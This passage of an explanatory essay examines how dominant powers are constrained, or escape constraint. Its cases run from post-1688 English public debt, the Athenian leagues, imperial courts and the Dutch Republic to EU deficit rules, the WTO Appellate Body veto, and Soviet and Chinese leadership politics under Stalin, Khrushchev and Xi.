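| 1730 | 5.6 | 51.4 | 3% (in 1731) |

In nine years the government's debt grew from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. Interest rates fell, even though such a sudden increase in borrowing would normally raise them, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders saw much less risk.

Other studies find a much less impressive fall in rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Their earlier working paper, *Constitutions and Commitment*, which has the same title as the article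 it disputes, finds that the extra interest lenders charged for risk rose in the decades after the revolution.

Cox, like Pincus and Robinson, answers that interest rates are a poor measure of trust in a king. Suppose he borrows £100 for a year. If he defaults, he saves £110 at 10% interest and £140 at 40%, so a higher rate makes default more tempting. Sensible lenders therefore refuse to lend him much, and the rates on the few loans they make reveal little. The amount of lending is more informative. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715.

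This seems a good answer, because lenders would not have lent so much more, so suddenly, unless they trusted the new government more than the old one. But Sussman and Yafeh's evidence rules out the simpler story that Parliament's constraints on the king quickly made England's credit cheap.

It is also unclear whom the lenders were trusting. Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* that having several bodies with a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect lenders. A single assembly controlled by the government's creditors would repay them, while two houses full of landowners might default so that they could cut the tax on land. Most members of both English houses were landowners, and financiers held only 10–15% of the seats in the Commons.

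The financiers did well because they belonged to the Whig party. Whig landowners voted to repay the debt, and in return the financiers supported them on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. Between 1694 and 1715 the Bank of England had thirty Whig directors and three Tory ones.

In 1710 Queen Anne replaced her Whig ministers with Tories, who then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay higher interest on long-term loans. The next year it forced holders of short-term navy debt to exchange it for shares in the new South Sea Company. Interest rates fell sharply after the Whigs returned to power in 1715. Stasavage estimates that between 1690 and 1730 the government paid about two percentage points less in interest when Whigs controlled both houses than when Tories did. His estimate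 relies on few loans, and peace also helped lower rates in 1715. But England had already been at war for eight years when rates rose in 1710, which suggests that war alone did not cause the rise.

Stasavage's evidence is a serious problem for North and Weingast's account of debt, but a much smaller one for the claim that Parliament constrained the monarch. Lenders worried about which party controlled Parliament because Parliament now made the decisions. Anne could not levy taxes on her own authority in either 1709 or 1711. The Tories were, if anything, stricter than the Whigs about royal spending. They had pushed through a law requiring an election at least every three years, partly because they expected frequent elections to make members refuse new taxes.

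The evidence that the settlement also made England richer is weaker. The encyclopedia article *The Glorious Revolution of 1688* calls the claim about secure property and economic development the more contentious one. Pincus and Robinson largely agree with critics that private property was about as safe before 1688 as after it. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, finds that modest earlier improvements in the city's credit market had helped to lower the cost of capital. Cox does see a clear effect on projects that needed official permission. Average investment in roads and rivers rose from £5,000 in 1660–1688 to £11,600 in 1689–1749. Kings had once sold competing rights to such projects, but after the revolution only Parliament could grant them.

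### Who constrained Parliament?

The settlement made Parliament strong enough to dominate others itself. North and Weingast argue that it did not repeat the king's abuses, because public spending needed the agreement of both the Crown and Parliament, and independent courts protected private rights. They add that this balance weakened later in the eighteenth century as the Crown lost power.

There were signs of trouble much earlier. The Whigs had a majority in the House of Lords that could block the Tory government, so in 1712 Anne created twelve new Tory lords. The Lords kept their veto, but the people it was supposed to restrain had chosen enough members to make it harmless. After the Whigs took control in 1715, Parliament audited the government's spending much less often. Cox attributes this to one-party rule, since a majority has little interest in investigating its own ministers. In 1716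 the Whigs extended the limit between elections from three years to seven and applied the change to the sitting Parliament, giving themselves four more years.

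## Leagues and federations with one dominant state

An English king depended on ministers, officers and taxpayers who could turn against him. The dominant member of a league of states has its own government, treasury and army, and the other members cannot dismiss it. They can refuse it money or troops, fight it, or leave. The same is largely true of a *federation*, a union of states or provinces that keep their own governments but accept some common decisions. If a league or federation can punish a member only by using the strength of the others, a member should be harder to punish the larger its share of the total strength.

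### How Athens turned an alliance into an empire

In 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven back a Persian invasion, Athens and many cities around the Aegean Sea formed an alliance to continue the war. Historians call it the Delian League because its council and treasury were on the island of Delos. Each city had one vote in the council, and Athens commanded the fleet. The Athenian Aristides worked out what each city should contribute.

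An allied city could send warships or pay a yearly tribute, the *phoros*. According to the historian Thucydides, most cities came to prefer paying because their citizens disliked long campaigns away from home. Athens spent the money on its own fleet. Suppose Athens began with 100 ships and its allies with 150. If the allies replaced 50 of their ships with payments and Athens built 50 more, Athens would have 150 and the allies 100. Each exchange saved a city some trouble and had little effect by itself, but together the exchanges left the allies unable to resist Athens.

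Naxos tried to leave the Delian League around 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos revolted in 465 BC in a dispute over mines on the mainland. Sparta secretly promised to help by invading Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt of its own serfs kept its army at home. After a siege of more than two years, Thasos gave up its ships, walls and mines.

In Thucydides' history, envoys from Mytilene, a city on Lesbos, explain in 428 BC why the allies' votes had not protected them. They say that there were too many voters to unite, and that Athens had used the stronger allies against the weaker ones first, so that the strong would have no one left to help them. Thucydides may have composed much of this speech himself, but it fits the sequence of events. By 440 BC only Samos, Chios and the cities of Lesbos still had substantial fleets, and Athens defeated Samos the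 following year. When Mytilene's revolt failed in 427 BC, the Athenians voted to kill all its men, but changed their minds the next day and executed about a thousand instead.

The Athenians had moved the treasury from Delos to Athens by 454 BC. The allied council probably stopped meeting around then, leaving the allies no shared body in which to object. Athens also settled its citizens on allied land, where they kept their citizenship and could watch the local population. After a revolt in 446 BC, the people of Chalcis had to swear never to rebel against Athens and to denounce anyone who did. The empire fell only in 404 BC, when Sparta defeated Athens with the help of Persian money.

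### The written promises of 377 BC

By 378 BC many Greeks resented Sparta's dominance, and Athens wanted to lead an alliance against it. Athens first had to persuade other cities that it would not treat them as it had treated Naxos and Thasos. Early in 377 BC its assembly passed a decree, proposed by a citizen named Aristoteles, and displayed it on a stone in the main square. The stone eventually listed about sixty states.

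The decree promised each ally its freedom and a constitution of its own choosing, with no garrison, governor or tribute. Athens gave up all Athenian-owned land in the allies' territory and barred Athenians from acquiring more. Anyone who proposed changing these terms would lose his citizenship and property and face trial before the Athenians and their allies, with death or exile as the penalty. The allies also had their own council in Athens, with no Athenian members.

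Because the decree listed specific past abuses, the allies could easily recognize a breach. Punishing one was harder, because the penalties applied to individual Athenians and Athens still had the largest fleet. The alliance also lost its main purpose in 371 BC, when Thebes broke Sparta's power at the battle of Leuctra. Athens kept collecting money, which it called "contributions" rather than tribute. In 365 BC it captured Samos from a Persian garrison and later replaced many of the inhabitants with Athenian settlers. Samos wasn't a member of the league, so this did not break the decree, but it was what the decree had promised never to do to members. Ingham's theory of acts that are permitted but look like violations fits this case well.

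In 357 BC Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium left the league with help from Mausolus, the ruler of Caria on the nearby mainland. They defeated two Athenian fleets. Athens recognized their independence in 355 BC, after Persia threatened to intervene.

The historian Jack Cargill has argued that Athens kept most of its promises to league members and never rebuilt its empire. That may be right, but Athens was also much poorer than it had been in the fifth century and often could not pay its crews, so it is hard to tell how much the decree constrained Athens and how much Athens lacked the means to break its promises. The revolt is clearer evidence of a constraint. Athens had defeated Naxos and Thasos when they rebelled one at a time, but the four cities of 357 BC rebelled together, with their own ships and a foreign ally.

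### Imperial justice in Mecklenburg and Prussia

The Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred mostly German territories, had a much more elaborate legal system than either Athenian league. In 1495 its assembly, the Diet, banned private wars between members and created a supreme court, the Imperial Chamber Court. The emperor soon set up a second court, the Aulic Council, over which he had more control. Subjects could often sue their own rulers in these courts.

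Neither court had soldiers. If a prince ignored a judgment, the court could appoint other princes, usually his neighbors, as commissioners to enforce it with their own troops at his expense. They had a reason to act because they could hold some of his land until he paid. If he still resisted, the emperor could impose the *imperial ban*, which stripped him of his rights and possessions. From 1711 the emperor needed the Diet's consent for this.

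The procedure worked against Karl Leopold, who became duke of Mecklenburg-Schwerin in 1713. He wanted a larger army and taxed his nobles for it without their consent. He married a niece of Peter the Great in 1716, and Russian troops moved into the duchy. The nobles complained to the Aulic Council, which in 1717 ordered the rulers of Hanover and Brunswick-Wolfenbüttel to intervene. They waited until most of the Russians had left, then sent in about 12,000 men in 1719. The duke's troops won a skirmish, but he fled, and commissioners took over his finances. In 1728 the council suspended him and put his brother in charge.

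Karl Leopold clearly wanted to rule without his nobles' consent and had the soldiers to do it, so the Empire did constrain him. But his neighbors had their own reasons to act against him. The elector of Hanover, who was also King George I of Great Britain, wanted the Russians out of northern Germany, and Hanover held several districts of Mecklenburg until 1768 as security for its costs. The court's order might have achieved little if no stronger neighbor had wanted to carry it out.

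Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony, another member of the Empire, in August 1756. The emperor ordered him to withdraw, and in January 1757 the Diet voted to raise an army against him. Frederick had about 150,000 soldiers. Hanover, which had helped enforce the judgment against Mecklenburg, was now on his side because Britain was his ally. When an imperial notary tried to serve Prussia's envoy to the Diet with a summons for the imperial ban, the envoy had him thrown out. In November 1757 Frederick's army of about 22,000 routed a French and imperial force nearly twice as large at Rossbach. Protestant princes opposed the ban, and the emperor never imposed it.

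Frederick still had to fight Austria, France and Russia for years, in a war that may have killed a tenth of Prussia's population. When it ended in 1763, he gave back Saxony but kept Silesia, the rich province he had taken from Austria in the 1740s. Austria fought mainly to recover Silesia and would probably have done so without a vote of the Diet, so the war is poor evidence that the imperial procedure worked.

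A case from fifty years earlier suggests that the ban depended on military victory. In 1706 the emperor banned the elector of Bavaria, who had joined France in a war against him. The emperor's side had already beaten the elector at Blenheim and occupied his lands. He got them back in 1714 as part of the peace with France.

### Was Holland constrained, or did it lead?

The seven provinces of the Dutch Republic, which had united against Spain in 1579, each had one vote in their common assembly, the States General. War, peace and new taxes were supposed to require unanimity. In the seventeenth century Holland, the largest province, paid about 58% of the common budget, while the next largest contributor, Friesland, paid less than 12%. Holland could therefore withhold more money than the other six provinces combined.

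The other provinces clearly overruled Holland in 1618, during a religious dispute. Holland insisted that each province should settle its own church affairs, and its leading official, Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, had let towns hire their own soldiers. A majority in the States General called a national church synod over Holland's objections and sent the army's commander, Maurice of Nassau, to disband the hired soldiers. Maurice arrested Oldenbarnevelt, and a special court had him beheaded in 1619. However, Amsterdam and several other towns in Holland supported Maurice, so the majority faced a divided province.

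After peace with Spain in 1648, Holland wanted a much smaller army. The other provinces and the new commander, William II of Orange, resisted. In 1650, without waiting for the others to agree, Holland dismissed some of the troops it paid for. With the backing of the States General, William arrested six of Holland's leading men and sent an army to Amsterdam. The city shut its gates, then gave in on the size of the army. But William died of smallpox that November. Holland got its smaller army and left his office of *stadtholder*, the province's chief magistrate, vacant for the next 22 years.

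During those years Holland mostly led. In 1654 it secretly promised the English ruler Oliver Cromwell that it would never appoint a prince of Orange as stadtholder. The other provinces objected when they found out, but Holland kept the promise as long as the peace with England required it. Holland's vote in the States General counted the same as Overijssel's, but Holland contributed money that Overijssel could not replace.

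Equal voting gave the smaller provinces a real chance to delay or refuse, and Holland often had to bargain with them. Holland also needed them as a buffer against attack from the east, so some of its restraint was self-interest. The smaller provinces stopped something Holland badly wanted only when a military commander supported them. Holland paid for most of his army, but he had his own reasons for using it, and the constraint placed on Holland in 1650 ended within months of his death.

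### The vote that spared France and Germany

The European Union (EU) can, under its treaties, fine members that use the euro and borrow too much, though it has no army to send against them. In 1997, largely because Germany insisted, its members adopted the Stability and Growth Pact, which required governments to keep their yearly deficits below 3% of national output. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors budgets and recommends action to the Council of national ministers, which decides. A decision against a government required two-thirds of the weighted votes, not counting that government's own.

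By 2003 both France and Germany had broken the deficit limit. On 25 November the Council voted on the Commission's recommendations to order each to cut its deficit. The Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) records that neither recommendation got the required majority. The ministers instead adopted their own text, which put the procedures "in abeyance" in return for promises from the two governments. According to RFE/RL (2003), the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain were the only euro members that opposed sparing them.

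France and Germany could vote on each other's cases, but excluding Germany from the vote on France would not have changed the result. France, Germany and Italy had 10 votes each, and Luxembourg had 2. In the vote on France, the other eleven euro members had 60 votes, so the Commission needed 40. Its four supporters had 20. Without Germany, the Commission would have needed 34 of 50 votes and still had only 20.

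But the text suspending the procedures also needed a two-thirds majority. If the ministers voted as RFE/RL reported, it got exactly 40 of 60 votes in France's case. Without Germany's 10 votes, it would have had 30 of 50, which was too few. France and Germany could therefore each have avoided an order without the other's vote, but they needed each other's votes to get a formal suspension.

The European Central Bank warned of "serious dangers" in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* (2003), and the Commission sued the Council. In July 2004 the Court of Justice (2004) annulled the conclusions because the Council had set aside its own rules. But it held that a failed vote is not a decision, so nobody could challenge the ministers' failure to act. The court could therefore stop the Council from inventing a lenient procedure but could not make ministers punish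 anyone. A German official made the same point in DW's *Germany Welcomes Court Ruling* (2004): "There is no automatism in the deficit procedures." The Council closed both cases in 2007, after the two deficits had fallen, without fining either country.

### Do large countries break the deficit rules more often?

In a 2004 article, the economists Marco Buti and Lucio Pench asked why large countries flouted the pact. They answered in part that budget discipline benefits small, open economies more, so small countries have more reason to comply even without the threat of a fine. If so, a small country's good record does not show that the EU constrained it. Size does not seem to fully explain compliance, however. In a database compiled by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, France and Italy have poor records, but so do Greece and Portugal.

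The EU's treatment of offenders is better evidence. In March 2012 the Council voted to suspend about €495 million in development funds for Hungary over its deficit, and in the same week ministers gave Spain an easier deficit target. The Council lifted Hungary's suspension in June, before it took effect, after Hungary made changes. In 2015 the Council extended France's deadline for the third time. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked the next year why France got such treatment and replied, "because it is France."

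By then the EU had tried to stop ministers from protecting one another. Under a 2011 reform, some penalties that the Commission proposed for euro members took effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against them. A group of friendly governments could therefore no longer block a fine by withholding their votes. But the Commission could still be lenient, and in 2016, when Spain and Portugal were due to be fined, it recommended fines of zero.

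EU rules adopted in 2024 judge governments mainly by how fast their spending grows. Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026) gives the 2025 deficits as 7.8% of output for Romania, 7.2% for Poland, 5.2% for Belgium and 5.1% for France. All four have open deficit procedures, but in November 2026 the Commission took no further steps against any of them. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) reports that the Commission was keeping eight of the ten open procedures on hold, including those against France and Italy. It recommended stepping up the other two, against Bulgaria and Hungary, which together produce only about 2% of the EU's output.

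The Commission found that Germany had breached the deficit limit and that extra defense spending explained only part of the excess. But according to il Giornale's *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026), the Commission decided that opening a procedure was "not justified at this stage" because the unexplained part was small and the forecasts were uncertain.

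The evidence that this is favoritism toward large states is mixed. The European Commission's *Report prepared in accordance with Article 126(3) of the Treaty* (2026), published in June, examined Germany, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia. By November only Bulgaria had an open procedure, so three small states had avoided one along with Germany. France's case leaves more room for suspicion. In June the Commission saw a risk that French spending would grow by 1.4% in 2026 instead of the agreed 1.2%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*, yet it judged France's compliance sufficient. The Commission may have been right that the gap was small, but when a rule depends on such judgments, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable exception from a favor to a powerful member.

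### How the World Trade Organization constrained the United States

On 4 December 2003, President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on imported steel that he had planned to keep for three years. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had just ruled against them. The WTO cannot fine a government that ignores a ruling, but it can authorize the country that brought the case to impose tariffs of its own. The EU had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, some of them from states that mattered in the next presidential election. Bush said the steel tariffs had done their job, and American companies that used steel had also complained about them, but the timing strongly suggests that the EU's threat mattered.

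The threat was credible because the EU's market was about as large as the American market. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antiguans, so two years later the WTO authorized the country to retaliate by suspending protection for American copyrights and patents, up to a value of $21 million a year. The United States did not open its market to Antigua's gambling companies.

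Brazil, which was between the two in size, won a case against American cotton subsidies. From 2010 the United States paid about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers, so that Brazil would not retaliate while most of the subsidies continued. In 2014 the United States settled the dispute with a final payment of $300 million. This counts as a constraint because Brazil made the United States pay for breaking the rules, but for years the United States could afford to pay rather than comply.

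Large members have usually complied in the end. Bruce Wilson, who headed the WTO's legal division, found in 2007 that losing governments had almost always promised to comply and in most cases had done so. The exceptions can drag on for decades. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, the Office of the United States Trade Representative was still reporting on unfinished compliance in four cases the United States had lost, including one about Japanese steel that dates from 2001. It was also still complaining about the EU's slow approval of genetically modified crops, an issue on which the EU had lost a case.

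### The court without judges

Before 2019, a losing government could appeal to the Appellate Body, a panel of seven judges whose rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. But appointing a judge requires consensus, so any member can veto an appointment. The United States vetoed new appointments, and by 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear cases.

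Successive American governments have said that the judges exceeded their powers by creating obligations that members never accepted. In its April 2026 statement, the trade office argued that this would subject the United States to rules its Congress had not approved. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* lists the cotton case among the rulings it objects to. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that President Joe Biden's administration also kept the veto. The policy was therefore not simply a quarrel between Donald Trump and the WTO.

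Whether or not this complaint is fair, the veto also lets any government that loses a WTO case block the ruling. A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court with no judges stays pending indefinitely. In February 2026 the United States lost a panel case over tax credits and appealed to the body it had emptied (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Other governments can do the same when they lose to the United States, so the veto also weakened the rules that protected American exporters.

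On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's appeals court for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States blocked that request too. WTO rules let it do so only once, but it could still appeal an unfavorable ruling to the appeals court, which has no judges. Some members have agreed to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined this arrangement.

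The weakness of the WTO's Appellate Body was that the United States could veto the appointment of judges who ruled on its own conduct. The American use of that veto to disable the body is some evidence that it had been a real constraint, since a government has little reason to disable a court whose rulings it can safely ignore.

### When the others are stronger but divided

Enforcement in these unions generally weakened as the offender's share of the total grew. Mecklenburg had roughly 1% of the Empire's people, and Hungary produced less than 1% of the EU's output in 2012. Germany and France together produced about half of the euro area's output in 2003. But the offender's share matters less than how much of their strength the other members will use. If the offender has a share *s* of the total strength and the others commit a fraction *f* of theirs, they outweigh it only if *f*(1 − *s*)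 > *s*. If they commit half, they can outweigh any offender with less than a third of the total. If they commit only a fifth, the limit falls to a sixth.

This helps explain the exceptions. Two neighbors were enough to occupy Mecklenburg, but the Empire needed most of its princes to fight Prussia, and some of them fought on Prussia's side. The EU was large enough to make the United States give way over steel on its own. The 132 governments that want the WTO's judges back together trade far more than the United States does, but none of them has yet put enough pressure on Washington to make it give up its veto.

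## Ruling committees in one-party states: the Soviet Union and China

Members of a dictator's ruling committee usually have no army or treasury of their own, unlike the governments that oppose the United States at the WTO. The dictator can dismiss them, his police may be tapping their telephones, and no court will hear a complaint against him. They can therefore hold him to a bargain only by threatening to overthrow him.

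Dictators have good reason to fear insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik classified the falls of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers and army officers removed 205 of them, or 68%, while popular uprisings removed about 11%. The count leaves out dictators who died peacefully in office, so it doesn't show what share of all dictators insiders removed. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) add that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships in those years broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military.

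### Svolik's dictator and his allies

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who has agreed to share power with his allies. He wants more than his share, and his position helps him take it, for example by replacing a minister or the commander of the palace guard. The allies can revolt, but they can't see everything he does, and much of what they do see could be innocent. If he dismisses a general for stealing, for example, the general may really have been stealing. Each power grab that goes unpunished makes the dictator stronger, so a later revolt is less likely to succeed.

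Suppose an ally's position is worth 10 if the dictator is keeping the bargain and 4 if he is breaking it. A successful revolt restores the 10, and a failed one leaves the ally with nothing. If a revolt has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 6 on average. An ally who is certain that the dictator is breaking the bargain will revolt, because 6 is more than 4. An ally who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the dictator is breaking it will stay quiet, because staying quiet is worth 7 on average.

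| Chance that a revolt succeeds | How likely a breach must seem before revolt pays |
|---|---|
| 70% | More than 50% |
| 60% | More than 67% |
| 50% | More than 83% |
| 40% | Revolt does not pay even if the breach is certain |

If each unpunished grab lowers the chance of a successful revolt by ten percentage points, a dictator who starts in the first row of the table needs only three grabs to be safe. He can also be more blatant each time. Allies who look ahead will therefore revolt on weaker evidence than the table suggests, but this means they will sometimes overthrow a dictator who was keeping his word.

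Svolik calls a regime a *contested autocracy* as long as the dictator's allies can credibly threaten to revolt, and an *established autocracy* once the dictator has gained too much power for them to do so. Few dictators gain that much power, but those who do can expect to stay until they die or outsiders remove them. A committee that meets regularly can help the allies while the regime is still contested, because its members learn what the dictator is doing and what the others think of it.

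### How Stalin outgrew the Politburo

In April 1922 the Central Committee, the body that formally elected the Soviet party's leaders, made Joseph Stalin its general secretary. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, the job was meant to be managerial, but it gave him control over appointments, information and discipline. The Politburo, a committee of about seven men, made the main decisions, and several of its members were much better known than Stalin.

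Lenin, the party's founder, soon warned in a note dictated after a stroke that Stalin had "concentrated immense power in his hands", in the translation that the historian Boris Souvarine gives. He later added that the party should find someone else for the post. The Central Committee considered the note in May 1924, after Lenin's death. Two of Stalin's Politburo colleagues, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, defended him because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, the founder of the Red Army.

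By the end of 1925 Trotsky had lost his military post, and Zinoviev and Kamenev had turned against Stalin. The two lost the vote at that year's party congress by 559 to 65. Nikolai Bukharin helped Stalin defeat them, but in 1929 Stalin drove Bukharin off the Politburo too. A united Politburo could probably have dismissed Stalin in 1924, but its members helped him defeat one another.

The traditional explanation for the lopsided votes is a "circular flow of power". Stalin appointed local party secretaries, the secretaries picked the delegates to party congresses, and the delegates elected a leadership that kept Stalin in office. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian (2022) sides with historians who doubt this, because local parties were still electing their delegates. He puts more weight on Stalin's control over who discussed which questions. From 1923 to 1925, a small group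 settled important questions before the full Politburo met, to keep Trotsky from influencing them. Stalin also had the 1924 congress discuss Lenin's note in separate delegations rather than in open session. In *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, Harris (2017) also rejects the view that Stalin simply hijacked the party.

However, appointments could have mattered even if they made no one grateful. A local secretary whom Moscow could transfer at any time had good reason not to join the losing side, even if he had won his seat at the congress fairly.

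Once Stalin had won, his supporters were no safer than his rivals. Rigby (1983) finds that four-fifths of the Central Committee members of 1934 were gone by 1939, most of them dead. Nearly all of these people had joined Stalin's side in the 1920s or owed their promotion to him. Some of his closest associates survived, including Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, but by the late 1930s the full Politburo met only a few times a year. In December 1948 it voted to expel Molotov's wife from the party. Molotov abstained, then apologized to Stalin for it, and kept his seat while the police arrested her. By then Stalin's rule was an established autocracy in Svolik's sense.

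### The vote Khrushchev lost in 1957

When Stalin died in March 1953, his colleagues tried to prevent anyone from taking his place. Within four months they arrested the man they feared most, the police chief Lavrenty Beria. In 1954, Torigian reports, Chinese officials asked a visiting Soviet delegation who its top leader was, and the delegation answered "collective leadership".

Nikita Khrushchev, who now held Stalin's old party post, moved against his colleagues one at a time. In 1955 Molotov helped him remove the premier, Georgy Malenkov, and later said of this, "Khrushchev tricked me." In 1956 Khrushchev took the foreign ministry away from Molotov. By then he had also replaced 45 of the 84 party secretaries who ran the republics and regions. In May 1957 he criticized Molotov in front of a gathering of intellectuals, many of whom were not party members. Even his ally Anastas Mikoyan thought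 this went too far.

The next month, seven of the eleven members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then known, tried to remove him. They had different views on policy, but Torigian finds that Khrushchev's habit of deciding things alone united them against him. One of their aims was to have members take turns chairing the meetings.

Khrushchev's side replied that only the full Central Committee could dismiss him. The party's rules supported this, but the Central Committee had never overruled a majority of the Presidium. Mikoyan later wrote that the Committee would certainly have approved the dismissal if the Presidium had presented it as already decided.

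The majority never got the chance. Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister and a hero of the Second World War, had military planes bring Central Committee members to Moscow. A group of them, including another marshal and the head of the KGB, the political police, walked into the Presidium's meeting uninvited. Zhukov announced that the army would not support any removals from the leadership. Maksim Saburov, one of the seven, complained that it was "today military officers, and tomorrow tanks".

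When the Central Committee met, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. Khrushchev had approved executions too, but the head of the KGB was his ally, and a former police officer later said that the papers incriminating Khrushchev had been burned. The committee condemned Khrushchev's opponents as an "anti-party group", and the leading ones lost their posts.

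Many historians attribute the result to Khrushchev's popularity with regional secretaries, who had gained jobs and authority under him. That would explain why the Central Committee was friendly to him once it met, but not how it came to meet. *She Saved Him* argues that the usual accounts also overlook Ekaterina Furtseva, a party secretary who helped rescue him. It points out that the seven led the government and the state and ran ministries, while Khrushchev's allies controlled the army, the KGB and the party's own staff.

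Zhukov had shown that he could decide who led the country. Khrushchev dismissed him in October 1957. *The Anti-Party Group*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, attributes the dismissal to the threat Zhukov had come to pose. In 1958 Khrushchev also became premier.

### Why the plot of 1964 succeeded

For seven years nobody on the Presidium openly opposed Khrushchev. Then, in 1964, he let it be known that he would bring in younger members after his vacation. Mikoyan believed that this provoked the plot against him, because the other members now expected to lose their jobs whether they opposed him or not. In the example above, this would reduce the value of staying quiet to less than 4.

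The Ukrainian party leader, Petro Shelest, suggested that they hold a meeting to discuss the problem. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's deputy in the party, refused, because whoever spoke first would be the first to be removed. Instead, the plotters sounded people out in private over several months. They won over the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, and made sure that the defense minister would not step in to save Khrushchev. They also secured the support of the Central Committee before it met.

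That October they called Khrushchev back from the Black Sea and confronted him. When one speech dragged on, Aleksei Kosygin, soon to be premier, warned that if they kept talking, Central Committee members would come and carry them all out, as in 1957. Khrushchev gave in, and the Central Committee approved his removal the next day.

The rules for removing a party leader were essentially the same in 1957 and 1964. In 1957 Khrushchev's opponents had a majority on the Presidium but little other support, while in 1964 they also had the police and the Central Committee, and the army did not intervene. Torigian calls such contests a "knife fight with weird rules", which seems about right. The rules did matter, since both times the winners wanted a Central Committee vote to make their victory legitimate, but the side that had prepared the vote won it.

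The case also shows a problem with Svolik's two categories, which is that observers often can't tell a contested autocracy from an established one until somebody has tried a revolt. In 1963 Khrushchev looked like an established autocrat. Molotov later observed that thousands of pages of party records from 1957 to 1964 contained no trace of opposition to Khrushchev. The plotters weren't sure which kind of regime they lived in, and when Brezhnev heard that Khrushchev might have learned of the plot, he wept and said, "He will shoot all of us."

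After Khrushchev fell, the Central Committee resolved that nobody should again be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev kept to the letter of this rule throughout his eighteen years as party leader, but he pushed out or sidelined most of the men who had put him in power. In 1977 he took the post of head of state from one of them.

### China's retirement rules

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party until he died in September 1976. Within a month, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had four of Mao's leading radicals arrested, including Mao's widow. Hua did not ask the Central Committee first, because he was afraid of losing the vote. Deng Xiaoping, a veteran of the revolution with great prestige in the army, had eased Hua out of power by 1981.

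Deng and his colleagues introduced several rules to keep leaders from staying for life. The 1982 constitution limited the president and the premier to two consecutive five-year terms. The party set retirement ages for officials and created an advisory commission to let elderly leaders step down with dignity. Later an unwritten rule developed that leaders aged 68 or over at a party congress, held every five years, should leave the Politburo. But no written term limit clearly covered the two most powerful posts, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

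| Leader | Gave up the party leadership | Gave up command of the military |
|---|---|---|
| Deng Xiaoping | Never formally held it after Mao | 1989, aged 85 |
| Jiang Zemin | 2002, aged 76 | 2004, aged 78 |
| Hu Jintao | 2012, aged 69 | 2012, aged 69 |
| Xi Jinping | Has held it since 2012 | Has held it since 2012 |

The rules did not bind Deng. He forced out one general secretary, Hu Yaobang, in 1987 without following party procedure, and another, Zhao Ziyang, in 1989. The Politburo's Standing Committee, its inner core, rarely met because Deng preferred to give instructions directly. When a senior colleague asked Zhao to call a meeting, Zhao replied that he was "just a big secretary".

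Some scholars nevertheless think the decades after Mao saw real power-sharing. The World (2022) summarizes research by Leber and colleagues, who argue that a leader is constrained when an "old guard" of experienced figures has its own networks of loyalty and can act together. They say this arrangement lasted in China for more than thirty years. Torigian finds that Deng had no interest in sharing power and that the party never built institutions that could make him.

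Both can be right if the old guard constrained Deng's successors rather than Deng. Deng held no office in 1992, yet when he toured southern China and said that anyone who opposed economic reform should step down, Jiang soon backed reform. Deng's prestige constrained Jiang, but no rule could pass that prestige on to the next generation. Hu Jintao is the only leader who gave up all his posts on schedule. He had never dominated his colleagues and may not have wanted to stay, so his retirement is weak evidence that the rules could have forced out someone stronger.

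### Xi Jinping and the end of the term limit

By the time Xi took over in 2012, Deng and most of his generation were dead. Xi began an anti-corruption campaign that brought down a former member of the Standing Committee and two of the country's most senior generals. Corruption was widespread, so each arrest could be either honest law enforcement or the removal of a possible rival. Such ambiguous evidence makes the allies in Svolik's model hesitate.

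In January 2017 Torigian argued that Xi would probably face no real obstacle if he declined to name a successor at that year's party congress, because Deng had left no working institutions. Xi did not name one. In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to delete the limit on presidential terms. The presidency is largely ceremonial, so this gave Xi little new power, but it was a public signal that he meant to stay. Such a signal can help opponents coordinate, but by 2018 Xi had been promoting his own people and purging others for five years.

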